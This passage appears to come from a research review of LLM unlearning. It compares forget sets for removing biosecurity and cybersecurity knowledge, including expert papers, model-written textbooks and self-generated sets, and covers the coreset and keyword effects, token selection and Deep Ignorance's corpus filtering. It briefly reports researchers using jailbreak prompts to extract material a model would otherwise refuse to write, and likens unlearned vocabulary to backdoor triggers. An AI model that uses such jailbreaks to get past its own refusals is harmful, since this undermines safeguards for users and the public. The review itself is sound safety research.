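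These models may still have relied on what they had read about older flaws and common mistakes. A forget set could include that material, but not flaws that nobody has found yet. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level of cyber risk if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. A model could lose all the knowledge in the WMDP forget set and still have some of these abilities.

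Removing the skill itself would probably make the model worse at programming. Few developers would accept that, because programming is one of the main uses of these models, and defenders need the same skill to find and fix flaws.

### Why removing documents may still help

Yu, Chiang and colleagues (2025) continued training a language model on a large collection of cybersecurity text they had assembled, which improved its results on public cybersecurity tests by 15.9%. This indirectly supports removing such text, although a model that has never seen it might make up for some of the loss through general skill.

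Removal may also help more against some attackers than others. Li and colleagues point out that finding a flaw in an important target and building a way to exploit it takes great skill and sometimes years. Once someone has packaged the result in a ready-made tool, much less skilled people can use it. Operating such tools is largely a matter of knowing facts, and 454 of the WMDP questions are about breaking in and keeping control, where these tools are common. A model without this knowledge would be less useful to a beginner, at least if it couldn't look up the instructions online. Removing the knowledge would make less difference to an attacker whose model can find new flaws by itself.

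Filtering out the documents before training may work better than unlearning their contents afterwards. EleutherAI found that filtering suppressed a biology capability in a model with 6.9 billion weights, but the result may not carry over to security, which depends heavily on programming. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which studies removing individual tokens as well as whole documents from the training data, acknowledges that filtering is hard to get right for dual-use knowledge. It still considers filtering safer than relying on current post-training methods, because those are not robust enough.

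Like Li and colleagues, they suggest keeping a fully capable model for trusted users. A company could make this model by training the filtered public model on the missing material instead of starting from scratch. In their experiments, most of the benefit of filtering appeared early, so they expect this extra training to be reasonably efficient for the developer but still quite expensive for an attacker. For cybersecurity, this would give defenders access to the removed knowledge, but the public model would keep whatever hacking ability came from learning to program.

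## Forget sets written by language models

Little of the work behind the WMDP forget sets carries over to other subjects, so a developer removing a different kind of dangerous knowledge would have to start again with new experts. Several research groups have therefore asked language models to write the forget set.

### The textbook method

In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues start with only the name of a subject, such as "biosecurity". GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, names ten subdomains of it. For each subdomain, the model lists 20 points that a textbook should cover at each of four reading levels: elementary school, high school, undergraduate and PhD. It then writes five chapters on each of these 800 points, or 4,000 in all. The researchers split the chapters into sentences and keep the 20,000 longest as the forget set.

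The procedure doesn't define danger or check for it, and some of the text it produces is harmless. One of the biology samples in the paper is about involving local communities in biosecurity decisions. Another explains, in a style suited to children, that tea is part of daily life in many Asian cultures. A quarter of the 800 data points are written for elementary-school readers, so precision is probably very low.

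### How the researchers compared forget sets

Zhu and colleagues tested the textbook sets on two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, with three unlearning methods: RMU, Representation Rerouting (RR) and Erasure of Language Memory (ELM). They compared the textbook sets with the WMDP sets, which they call expert-curated, and with two cheaper alternatives, keyword sets and filtered sets. GPT-4o-mini wrote the keyword sets, producing 20,000 short facts about each subject without planning a textbook first. The filtered sets consist of existing documents that an automatic filter selected by subject. For cybersecurity, they also tested the competition write-ups from CTFtime.

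The filtered sets did badly, but the comparison was not quite fair. The filters selected for "Biology" and "Computer Science", while the textbook prompts specified biosecurity and cybersecurity. A forget set drawn from the whole of biology will damage a model's knowledge of biology.

To rank the results, the researchers combined forgetting and general ability into one number, the unlearning utility:

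$$U = -0.5\,S_f + 0.5\,S_r$$

S_f is the percentage change in accuracy on the WMDP questions for the target subject. S_r is the average percentage change on three general tests, MMLU, GSM8K (mathematics) and TriviaQA (general knowledge). Forgetting makes S_f negative, so the minus sign in the formula counts it as a gain. For example, RMU with the expert biology set lowered Mistral-7B's WMDP accuracy from 67.5% to 30.9%, a relative fall of 54.2%, and lowered its general scores by an average of 5.2%. The utility is half the difference between 54.2 and 5.2, or 24.5.

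Utility scores in biology and cybersecurity are not comparable. If Mistral-7B ended at exactly the 25% accuracy expected from guessing and lost nothing else, its utility would be 31.5 in biology but only 19.9 in cybersecurity, because its accuracy in cybersecurity was lower to begin with. The score also keeps rising as accuracy falls below 25%, although a model that gets 23% of the questions right has not necessarily forgotten more than one that guesses.

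### Is the generated text as good as the expert sets?

Zhu and colleagues conclude that their textbook sets perform about as well as the expert ones. The table gives the utility for each combination, where higher is better.

| Model and method | Biology, expert | Biology, textbook | Cybersecurity, expert | Cybersecurity, textbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, RMU | 24.5 | 22.4 | 19.7 | 19.5 |
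| Mistral-7B, RR | 29.4 | 21.5 | 2.0 | 20.3 |
| Mistral-7B, ELM | 18.8 | 13.5 | 13.9 | 14.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 28.4 | 15.5 | 18.1 | 17.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, RR | 26.3 | 21.4 | 22.9 | 22.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, ELM | 7.4 | 12.6 | 13.5 | 9.8 |

For cybersecurity, the claim holds up fairly well. The two sets score within a point of each other in four of the six cases. The textbook set averages higher (17.3 against 15.0), but only because the expert set failed badly with RR on Mistral-7B.

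In biology, by contrast, the expert set did better in five of the six cases and averaged 22.4, against 17.8 for the textbook set. The gap was largest with RMU on Llama-3-8B, which answered 71.0% of the biology questions correctly before unlearning. Unlearning on the expert papers reduced this to 27.8%, close to guessing, while the textbook set reduced it only to 49.2%. For the RMU runs in biology, utilities recalculated from the paper's individual test scores differ slightly from the published ones. The recalculated values nearly close the gap on Mistral-7B (25.5 against 25.3) but leave the gap on Llama-3-8B as large as before.

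Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Domains to Instances*, later tested the same textbook sets on Llama-3-8B and also found them weaker in biology. With ELM, the model's accuracy was 60.2% after unlearning with the textbook set and 32.2% with the expert set. In the earlier results, this combination of model and method was the only biology case in which the textbook set worked better.

The name of the subject may be part of the problem. Biosecurity is the field of protecting people from biological threats, so a textbook about it will include a lot on policy, ethics and prevention. Zhu and colleagues also tried to make the models forget the Harry Potter novels, a name that describes exactly what the model should forget. For the novels, the textbook set beat excerpts from the books in all six cases, perhaps because the test questions are about facts, which appear more directly in a textbook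 than in a story.

In a separate test, the researchers showed two large language models pairs of passages, one from the textbook set and one from another forget set, and asked which was more relevant to the subject. In biology, both models usually chose the textbook passages, even over the expert papers that worked better for unlearning. A virology paper may never mention biosecurity, while a chapter on biosecurity policy obviously does. A forget set can therefore closely match the name of a subject and still contain little of the knowledge that makes the subject dangerous.

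### What diversity adds

The three-step procedure is meant to produce more varied text than a model would by writing chapter after chapter on the same subject. To see whether this helps, Zhu and colleagues removed the steps one at a time. They measured variety with Self-BLEU, which compares the wording of each text with the others in the set; a higher score means more repetition. The utilities below are averages over both models and all three methods.

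| Steps kept | Biology, Self-BLEU | Biology, utility | Cybersecurity, Self-BLEU | Cybersecurity, utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.758 | 17.8 | 0.811 | 17.3 |
| Subdomains and reading levels | 0.880 | 13.5 | 0.880 | 17.4 |
| Subdomains only | 0.899 | 12.7 | 0.903 | 17.8 |
| None | 0.930 | 14.2 | 0.930 | 16.9 |

Every step made the text more varied. In cybersecurity, this made almost no difference to unlearning. In biology, the set made with all the steps did best, but the set made with none, which was the most repetitive, did better than the two made with only some of them.

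The effect on biology also varied by method, which the average does not show. With RMU, removing all the steps improved the result on both models, from 22.4 to 26.8 on Mistral-7B and from 15.5 to 20.3 on Llama-3-8B. With RR on Llama-3-8B, removing them cut the utility from 21.4 to 5.0, which accounts for about three-quarters of the overall decline. Variety therefore seems to matter a lot for some methods and may be a disadvantage for RMU. RMU pushes all hazardous text towards the same meaningless activation, which might be easier to learn from repetitive examples, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

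Self-BLEU also can't measure coverage, since it only compares the texts with each other. A textbook could describe six of ten kinds of lock in very different words and leave out the rest.

### The forget set and the method work together

The cybersecurity results make it hard to call any forget set good or bad in itself, because the damage depended on the combination of set, method and model. As the comparison with the CTFtime set showed, the expert set did Mistral-7B little harm with RMU but a great deal with RR. RR lowered that model's general ability by 33.3% with the expert set, but by only 1.9% with the textbook set. The combination of RR and the expert set did almost no harm to Llama-3-8B.

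The filtered biology set shows that forgetting can vary just as much. On Llama-3-8B, it had a utility of 4.9 with RMU and 22.9 with RR. It did better than the textbook set with RR but worse with RMU, so a study that used only one method would have ranked the two sets according to which method it chose.

Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, found the same kind of dependence with songs and books. They wanted models to stop reproducing 50 chosen works word for word but still be able to reproduce others and answer questions about all of them. They used a standard search method to find training documents that overlapped with the chosen works, then applied a fixed unlearning method to those documents. Afterwards, a model with 32 billion weights could reproduce 43% fewer passages from the chosen works, but a smaller model from the same family could reproduce only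 1% fewer. The larger model could also reproduce 31% fewer passages from the works that the researchers wanted to keep. In all their experiments, strong forgetting came with substantial losses of this kind.

Developers therefore can't assume that a forget set will work just because it worked in someone else's experiment. They have to test it again whenever the model or the method changes, which offsets some of the labour saved by having a language model write it.

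### Short sentences made from the test questions

In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) wanted sentences that contained one dangerous fact and as little else as possible, almost the opposite of the textbook.

Sondej and Yang took the facts from WMDP itself. Earlier researchers had removed duplicate questions and those that tested skill instead of knowledge. From the rest, Sondej and Yang kept questions with short answers, which left 189 in biology and 298 in cybersecurity. GPT-4.1 restated each fact in 20 simple sentences, but they used only three of these. Adding more made unlearning worse, probably because the later sentences were of lower quality. They also dropped questions on which their main model, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse than guessing, since there was nothing to remove. This left 144 questions in biology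 and 203 in cybersecurity.

Sondej and Yang keep the text this short because unlearning one fact easily damages others like it. They made a small model less likely to say that Paris is the capital of France, and by their measure this disrupted its knowledge that Madrid is the capital of Spain 84% as strongly. Most of the model's internal activity on the two sentences is the same, so a change aimed at one also affects the other. Extra words in a forget text add to the problem because unlearning acts on them too. An earlier set based on the same questions, for example, followed each fact with remarks about the need for careful oversight. Sondej and Yang report that leaving out unnecessary text greatly reduced the damage to general performance.

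CIR's headline result of 30 times less disruption than older methods is the ratio of two stopping limits. CIR was stopped when the model's loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%, and the other methods when it had risen by 3%. The result is still impressive, because CIR removed more knowledge within its limit than the older methods did within theirs. When held to 0.1%, the older methods lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. The knowledge was also harder to restore after CIR. But all the methods used the same short sentences, so the comparison does not show how much the sentences contributed.

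Building the forget set from the test questions also limits what the test can show. Sondej and Yang developed their method on a fifth of the questions and reported results on the rest, which protects against choosing settings that happen to suit particular questions. However, the forget set included sentences about the facts in the final test, so the results can't show whether forgetting spreads to facts outside the forget set. The results of *RepSelect*, which uses the same 189 biology questions, have the same limit. To measure that spread, researchers would have to write the sentences from some questions and test the model on others.

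With the collected texts, by contrast, a low score must come partly from forgetting that spreads beyond those texts. *SHRED* found a keyword from the correct answer in the WMDP papers for 92.9% of the biology questions, but many of these matches, like those in cybersecurity, were accidental. The same score can therefore indicate broad forgetting with one forget set and very narrow forgetting with another.

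Even a forget set that matches the test exactly does not guarantee precise forgetting. In one experiment, Jha and colleagues skipped the search and built the forget set from the passages they would use in the test. The models almost completely stopped reproducing the chosen works, but they also became less able to reproduce other works, and some lost general abilities.

Sondej and Yang say that making a model safe would require removing many times more facts than their sentences cover, and that the existing biology and cybersecurity sets consist mostly of harmless text. They think a better set would take experts a great deal of work to create and would be a security risk to publish. In their small experiment with the capital of France, unlearning the English sentence affected the German and Spanish versions about half as much as the English one, the Russian 16% as much and the Portuguese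 4% as much. If dangerous facts behave similarly, a forget set in English alone would remove them less thoroughly in other languages.

### Asking the model what it knows

An outside model such as GPT-4o-mini writes a forget set without information about what the target model has learned, so the set can omit facts the target has learned and include others it hasn't. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, tested the effect of both mistakes by training a model on facts about fictional authors and then unlearning some of them with gradient ascent.

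When the forget set covered only half of what the model knew about the target authors, the average probability it gave to the answers in the set fell from 99.5% to 31%. The probability fell to 62% for the omitted facts about the same authors, and almost as far, to 66%, for facts about other authors, which the model was supposed to keep. The drop for the omitted facts therefore came only from general damage to the model, not from forgetting that spread from the forget set. The researchers then expanded the forget set with facts that the model had never learned. These gave the training nothing specific to remove and mostly damaged other knowledge. The probability of the answers to be forgotten fell slightly further, to 29%, while that of the facts to keep fell to 41%.

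Gradient ascent is a crude method. Facts about invented people are also less connected than knowledge of biology, so forgetting may spread more in a hazard domain. Still, the results suggest a reason to build the forget set from the target model's own answers. Kim and colleagues ask the model what it knows about a person, break its answers into single facts, question it further about each, and keep the facts it repeats consistently.

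Xu and colleagues apply a similar idea to WMDP. The target model lists topics within the subject and writes short texts about them, until new texts no longer add much variety. The researchers then use jailbreak prompts to get material that the model would not otherwise write, and add question-and-answer pairs to which it assigns a high probability, a sign that it has memorised them. For biology, this produced 9,196 passages of 128 tokens, compared with 24,453 in the expert set.

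The table gives Llama-3-8B's WMDP accuracy after unlearning with three forget sets, where lower is better. Before unlearning, the model scored 71.1% in biology and 47.2% in cybersecurity. OBLIVIATE is a newer method from some of the same researchers.

| Method | Biology, expert | Biology, textbook | Biology, self-written | Cybersecurity, expert | Cybersecurity, textbook | Cybersecurity, self-written |
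|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.4 | 33.0 | 26.5 | 26.3 | 27.2 | 28.6 |
| ELM | 32.2 | 60.2 | 29.3 | 27.1 | 45.3 | 33.9 |
| OBLIVIATE | 32.1 | 59.2 | 24.4 | 25.7 | 28.0 | 26.5 |

In biology, the self-written set removed slightly more knowledge than the expert set with every method. With RMU it also did less harm to general knowledge, leaving MMLU accuracy at 62.7%, compared with 59.1% for the expert set and 45.0% for the textbook set, though with ELM it did more harm than either of the other sets. In cybersecurity, the expert set was best throughout. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the model knowing less about cybersecurity, which limited what it could write, and warn that the approach may work less well for any subject the target model knows little about.

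This limit matters because a model can often recognise or use a fact that it would leave out when asked about the subject in general. The stopping rule doesn't catch these omissions, because it only detects when the model has run out of new things to write, which may happen long before it has covered the hazard.

Refusal is a further limit, because a model that has learned to decline dangerous requests will tend to write cautiously about the knowledge the forget set needs. Zhu and colleagues asked Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B to write biosecurity textbooks, then used the textbooks as forget sets for RR. When Mistral-7B was the target, its own textbook gave a utility of 29.0, almost as good as the expert set, while Llama-3-8B's gave 12.7. When Llama-3-8B was the target, its own textbook gave 12.7 and Mistral-7B's gave 18.1. Llama-3-8B therefore wrote the less useful text for both models, although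 it knew slightly more of the WMDP biology. It may have been less willing to go into detail, or it may just have written worse textbooks. Either way, having the target model write its own forget set was not enough to guarantee a useful one.

Factual mistakes in the generated text seem to matter less than omissions. In *From Anchors to Supervision*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built forget sets about public figures by repeatedly questioning a model and following up on the names and events that kept recurring. Unlearning hardly changed when they varied the share of correct statements from none to all, but it weakened when they left out more of what the model knew.

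They could also measure what such questioning misses, because they had complete profiles of the fictional authors to check the answers against. Their method recovered six of the eight attributes they checked. Simply asking the model to write questions and answers about the fictional authors recovered three, including the parents' occupations, which the more elaborate method had missed. If that method can miss a quarter of the attributes checked in a short profile, the gaps could be much bigger in a subject as large as virology, where there is no complete profile to check against.

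*Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) has the model generate text freely and unlearn whatever it writes, while a retain set protects the one area the developer wants to keep. The developer doesn't have to list the hazards, so the method also covers those nobody thought of, as long as they lie outside that area. It could suit a model with a single narrow job, but for a general assistant, the retain set would have to represent everything people use it for.

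## How much of a forget set does the work

The expert biology set contains about 24,500 papers, but the standard RMU setup uses only the first 600, which is fewer than one paper for every two biology questions. In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that training on a random 5% of those 600, or 30 papers, could lower the WMDP biology score as much as training on all of them. They call this a coreset effect, after the term for a small subset that gives the same result as the full set.

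### The experiment

Pal and colleagues unlearned Zephyr-7B on random subsets of 1%, 5% and 10% of the texts (6, 30 and 60 texts). They repeated the experiment with five random draws and did the same for cybersecurity, where the full set was again the first 600 texts.

They used two methods, RMU and negative preference optimisation (NPO). Like gradient ascent, NPO makes the forget texts less probable, but its effect on a text weakens as that text becomes improbable. Its loss for one example can be written as

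$$\ell_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right), \qquad r=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here π_θ(y|x) is the probability the updated model gives to text y after input x, π_ref(y|x) is the same probability in the original model, and β is a positive setting. The ratio r starts at 1, and training pushes it down. When r is near zero, the loss is almost flat, so the text has little further effect on the weights. This makes NPO less likely than gradient ascent to ruin a model.

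The table gives percentage accuracy after unlearning in biology. The figures for the subsets are averages over the five draws.

| Forget texts | RMU, WMDP biology | RMU, MMLU | NPO, WMDP biology | NPO, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7 | 58.5 | 64.7 | 58.5 |
| All 600 | 30.5 | 57.5 | 25.9 | 52.2 |
| 60 at random | 27.6 | 56.7 | 25.5 | 50.7 |
| 30 at random | 28.0 | 56.7 | 27.5 | 54.1 |

The cybersecurity results were similar. RMU lowered accuracy from 44.5% to 26.4% with all 600 texts and to 26.7% with 30. NPO lowered it to 31.8% and 32.8%.

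Selecting the texts more carefully made little difference. Pal and colleagues tried texts that would change the model most, texts typical of a group of similar ones, and texts the model seemed to have memorised best. Most of the results were within the range of those from randomly drawn texts.

They also mixed the weights of a model unlearned on a subset with those of a model unlearned on all 600 texts. The WMDP score stayed roughly the same whatever the proportions, which suggests that both forget sets changed the model in much the same way. However, models unlearned on small subsets may regain the lost knowledge more easily.

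### Fewer texts, more passes

The small subsets worked only with longer training. RMU normally goes through the 600 texts once. Pal and colleagues used 10 passes over 60 texts, 20 passes over 30 texts and 100 passes over 6 texts, so the model processed 600 texts in every case, counting repeats. With 6 texts, RMU needed more than 70 passes to match the full set.

The amount of training therefore stayed the same, and only the number of different texts changed. For RMU, repeating a few papers seems to work as well as training on many. This fits the earlier results with generated textbooks, where RMU did better with the most repetitive set. NPO needed more variety and matched its full-set results only with about 5% of the set or more.

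The effect was less consistent on MUSE, a benchmark in which models forget Harry Potter books or BBC news articles. For the books, RMU worked about as well with 5% of the texts as with all of them. The score for how closely the model could reproduce passages, out of 100, fell from 99.6 to 5.4 with the full set and to 4.0 with the subsets. The subsets also did less harm to knowledge the model should keep. The score for that knowledge fell from 67.0 to 54.6 with the subsets and to 40.3 with the full set.

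The results for the news articles show that a random 5% is not always a safe substitute for the whole set. They varied widely between draws. After RMU with the 5% subsets, the score on questions about the articles averaged 13.0, with a standard deviation of 17.2. The full set had lowered it only from 62.9 to 54.7. With NPO, the full set stopped the model from reproducing the articles at all, while the 5% subsets left a reproduction score of 7.4.

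### The keyword explanation

Pal and colleagues suggest that a small number of keywords drives the effect. To test this, they had OpenAI's o1 model pick out the keywords in each biology subset. They kept only these keywords, in their original order, and ran RMU on them for 300 passes.

Running RMU on only a list of terms achieved most of the reduction in the WMDP score that complete texts did. When Pal and colleagues gave the resulting model the start of a forget passage, it continued with nonsense, as did the models unlearned on complete texts. A list of terms contains almost none of the facts in a paper, so the forget set evidently doesn't need to contain those facts for RMU to make a model fail questions about them.

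The keywords were also not specific to dangerous topics, because o1 was asked for words related to chemistry, biology or disease. Those would include much of the vocabulary of an ordinary medical paper.

Small subsets contain more of this vocabulary than their size suggests, because papers in the same field repeat the same terms. A random 5% of the texts had about 14% of the keywords in the full set. Pal and colleagues think this helps explain why so few papers are enough. But most of the keywords were still missing, and the model scored no higher on the test than it did after unlearning on the full set. Either the most common terms matter far more than the rest, or the effect of unlearning spreads beyond the words in the subset.

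### Does forgetting spread, or does the model react to words?

An optimistic explanation is that forgetting spreads from a few examples to the whole subject. Papers on related topics share concepts, so disrupting how a model processes thirty of them could also disrupt what it learned from the others. An approximate forget set would then be good enough, and the gaps left by question writers or search terms would matter less.

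The other explanation is that RMU trains the model to break down when certain vocabulary appears, and that the benchmark is too easy to distinguish this from a loss of knowledge. A model that can't process technical terms will fail a multiple-choice test full of them, even if it retains the knowledge being tested. Thirty papers would be enough because they contain enough of the terms, and the result would be weak evidence about coverage. Pal and colleagues take the keyword result as a sign that current unlearning tasks, or their scoring methods, are surprisingly simple. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* also warns that a low WMDP score alone is not enough evidence of selective forgetting.

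Other work supports the vocabulary explanation. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, found that a single token from the forget set can make an unlearned model misbehave on an otherwise harmless question. They compare this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in a model during training. In their account, unlearning links the forget tokens to the meaningless activations, so the tokens cause the same disruption wherever they appear. They conclude that the methods hide the target knowledge more than erase it. Ren et al. (2025), in *Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning*, report that even everyday words can have this effect if they are too common in the forget set.

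These results show that vocabulary can cause harm, but they don't rule out that real forgetting also spreads. Three comparisons would help to separate the explanations:

- **The same knowledge in different words.** Researchers could ask about the hazard without using terms from the forget set, and use those terms in harmless questions of equal difficulty. If forgetting spreads through the subject, the model should fail the hazardous questions and pass the harmless ones. If it reacts to vocabulary, the reverse should happen.
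- **Topics missing from the forget set.** In the lock example, a developer could unlearn articles about one kind of lock and test the model on the others, choosing kinds that share few technical terms. A large drop would be evidence of spread, provided that the model could still answer questions about fitting and repairing those locks.
- **A harmless forget set.** If ordinary biology papers lowered the WMDP score as much as the expert set does, the dangerous content of the expert set would not be what matters.

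Dang and colleagues' finding favours the vocabulary explanation for the part of the first comparison it covers. Whichever explanation is right, the effects have limits, since RMU left Zephyr-7B's chemistry score unchanged even though biology and chemistry share many terms and concepts.

Pal and colleagues also suspect that small subsets work because the forget texts are closely related. They expect the effect would be considerably weaker if the texts were independent. A hazard domain with several unrelated dangers would be closer to that case, so thirty random papers might miss some of them entirely.

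### Removing outliers to protect other knowledge

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *UPCORE*, reduced the forget set for a different reason, to limit collateral loss. They noticed that unlearning did more damage when the model's activations on the forget examples varied more. Across topics, the correlation between this variation and the model's remaining general ability was −0.71. They therefore removed the examples whose activations were most unlike the others, usually 10% of the set, and tested removals of up to 50%.

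The forget sets consisted of simple facts, such as where a university is located, grouped by topic. The table gives average scores for Llama-3.1-8B after gradient ascent, on a scale from 0 to 1. A lower score is better only in the first column.

| Forget set | Facts to forget | Related facts outside the topic | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.997 | 0.820 | 0.433 |
| Complete | 0.018 | 0.144 | 0.182 |
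| 10% removed at random | 0.011 | 0.104 | 0.211 |
| 10% removed as outliers | 0.017 | 0.190 | 0.350 |

Removing outliers from the forget set preserved much more general ability without weakening forgetting. The model forgot the outliers even though it hadn't trained on them. Its score on those facts fell from 1.00 to 0.05, and the same happened to facts that the researchers removed at random. This is direct evidence that forgetting spreads within a topic. But it also spread well beyond the topic, since even the best forget set left the model with less than a quarter of its original score on related facts.

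Removing outliers from a forget set in a hazard domain could lower its coverage, because an outlier may be an irrelevant document but may also be the only one about a rare danger. If 39 articles were about ordinary door locks and one was about a bank vault, the vault article would probably be the outlier. Patil and colleagues' results suggest that the model might forget the vault article's content even if that article were removed, but the researchers tested this only with simple facts on the same topic.

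### Selecting documents and tokens

Developers often start with only a few examples of what they want a model to forget. *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning* (2026) argues that success then depends on finding the right texts to forget and retain.

In *GRACE*, Bushipaka, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026) mixed 200 question-and-answer pairs from WMDP biology with 20,000 from general medicine. They trained models on the mixture and then used 20 of the WMDP pairs to look for the rest. Their method compares texts by their gradients, which describe how training on each text would change the model's weights. With Llama-3.1-8B, it found 82% of the remaining pairs, while a search for texts with similar meanings found 56%.

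Finding more of the pairs hardly affected forgetting. For each of four unlearning methods, the average forgetting score differed by at most 0.012, on a scale from 0 to 1, between ways of selecting the texts. Selection had a larger effect on the abilities the models kept. With one unlearning method on Llama, remaining ability scored 0.46 with the researchers' selection and 0.21 with the search by meaning. Part of this gain came from choosing a better retain set. When the researchers replaced only their forget set with one from the earlier antipodal search method, the score for another unlearning method fell slightly, from 0.57 to 0.55 in biology.

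Bushipaka and colleagues conclude that forgetting depends mainly on the unlearning method. But in Jha and colleagues' experiments with songs and books, the method and the forget set both mattered a great deal. The same forget sets reduced the number of passages that models could reproduce from the chosen works by an average of 10.5%, 32.8% or 98.2%, depending on the method. The method that averaged 10.5% reached 100% with forget sets built from the test passages.

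Several recent methods select tokens within each document, which addresses RMU's equal treatment of funding statements and sensitive paragraphs. They differ in how they decide which tokens matter:

- *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) compares the model's predictions with and without access to the forget set. It then unlearns only the tokens that score above a threshold, or gives them more weight.
- *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) gives more weight to tokens where the model is uncertain what comes next, because these tend to carry more information.
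- *Learning What to Forget* (2026) learns the weights during unlearning, using both the forget and retain losses.

*SHRED* also acts on only part of each text, by default the half of the tokens that carry the most information. On facts about fictional authors, acting on 50–75% of the tokens balanced forgetting and general ability better than acting on all of them. But the method has little effect on knowledge that isn't in the forget texts, as shown by how little it reduced WMDP cybersecurity scores. The forget set's coverage may therefore matter more when the method is more precise, because a method that affects only the selected facts can't make up for missing ones.

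Coverage also matters more when developers delete documents and retrain the model. In *Distributional Unlearning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025) found that removing a subject from a dataset required far fewer deletions when the documents were chosen carefully than when they were chosen at random. *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions* (2026) likewise describes random partial removal as inefficient and notes that finding every document on a subject may be difficult.

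This doesn't contradict Pal and colleagues, because RMU can disrupt a model's handling of a whole subject with thirty papers, while deleting thirty papers leaves the others in the training data. If a developer deleted three of fifty articles on how to open locks, a new model could still learn from the other 47.

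## Using a forget set to filter the whole training corpus

To keep a subject out of a model by deleting documents, a developer has to find nearly every document about it in the training corpus, the text the model learns from. A modern corpus has hundreds of millions of documents, too many for experts to read, and the papers they have already chosen for the forget set are a tiny part of it. But the developer can work out what sets those papers apart from ordinary text, search the corpus for documents with the same features, and train a new model without them.

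RMU trains on the forget texts, while a filter uses them only as examples for recognising other documents. In the lock example, the 30 articles with instructions that are in the forget set might supply enough vocabulary to find the other 20. They would be less help in finding articles about kinds of lock they never mention.

### How Deep Ignorance searched the corpus

*Deep Ignorance* (ICLR 2026) is a detailed public test of this approach. Researchers from EleutherAI, the AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford used the 24,453 papers in the WMDP biology forget set to filter the training data of new models.

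To make a list of terms, the researchers used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to go through 15,231 of the papers and pick out scientific terms that rarely appear in everyday writing. They kept other papers back for testing. The model then checked each term separately and rejected those it didn't classify as relevant to biological risk. The researchers also dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology, keeping a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in the hazardous papers. This threshold is fairly low, since a term could meet it and still appear more often in harmless papers than in hazardous ones. The final list had 6,178 terms.

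Any document containing two or more of these terms counted as suspect. Searching for words takes very little computing power, and this step cleared about 92% of the web documents.

A classifier could then check the suspect documents. For this classifier, the researchers trained ModernBERT-Large, a small language model, to estimate the probability that a text is hazardous, using 67,517 documents labelled hazardous and 130,667 labelled harmless.

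The WMDP papers alone would have given the classifier a narrow range of writing to learn from, because nearly all of them are scientific articles and the same knowledge might appear online in a lecture or an exam. The researchers therefore had a language model rewrite each hazardous paper as a lecture transcript, an exam and a more readable graduate-level article. They also added about 75,000 web documents that the term list had flagged and Llama 3.3 70B had labelled, and split these between training and testing. About two-thirds of the hazardous training examples were rewrites, which added variety in writing but no new hazards.

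EleutherAI set the classifier to remove a document if any part of it had more than a 1.05% chance of being hazardous. Such a low threshold would remove many harmless documents, but the researchers preferred this to missing hazardous ones. Building the filter and running both steps on all the data added 0.83% to the computation needed to train a model.

### What the filtered models knew

The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. Every model learned from 500 billion tokens of web text and then from 50 billion tokens of a richer mixture, with more scientific papers and more questions and answers. The paper concentrates on two filters:

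- **The strong filter** used only the term list. It deleted every document with two or more of the terms, which was 8.42% of the web documents, or about 35 million out of 410 million. It also deleted 9.36% of the documents in the final mixture.
- **The weak filter** treated the web text in the same way. In the final mixture, it deleted only the documents that the classifier also judged hazardous, which was 4.96%.

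The table gives percentage scores for these filters and for a version that used the classifier in both stages. Guessing gives 25% on both biology tests. The multiple-choice test leaves out questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. In the other biology test, the model rates each possible answer without seeing the others. The last column averages scores on MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading.

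| Filter | WMDP biology, multiple choice | WMDP biology, answers rated separately | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strong | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Classifier in both stages | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

When the models rated each answer separately, the filtered ones scored at about the level of guessing. On the multiple-choice test, they scored about ten points above guessing. The strong filter removed 42% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing on that test, and the weak filter removed 50%. The filtered models may have kept some of the knowledge, worked out answers from general biology, or relied on clues in the answer options that the researchers hadn't eliminated.

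Filtering did little harm to general ability. The strong filter lowered the average score by half a point, while the weak filter appears to have raised it by almost two. Nearly all of that gain came from one test, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. Removing biology documents is unlikely to improve this skill, so the gain probably came from the documents that replaced them or from chance differences between training runs. The half-point loss could also be due to chance.

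The researchers compared filtering with applying circuit breaking, the approach behind Representation Rerouting, to the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking did slightly better on the multiple-choice test and slightly worse when the models rated answers separately. The main advantage of filtering was that the filtered models resisted attempts to retrain them on the missing knowledge for more than ten times as long as unlearned models had. Without that advantage, filtering would be hard to justify, because it requires training a model from the beginning.

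These were weak models even in 2025. EleutherAI stopped training the unfiltered one soon after it could answer half of the original WMDP biology questions, so the results don't show how much a far larger model would learn from the same filtered text.

### How many harmless documents a filter removes

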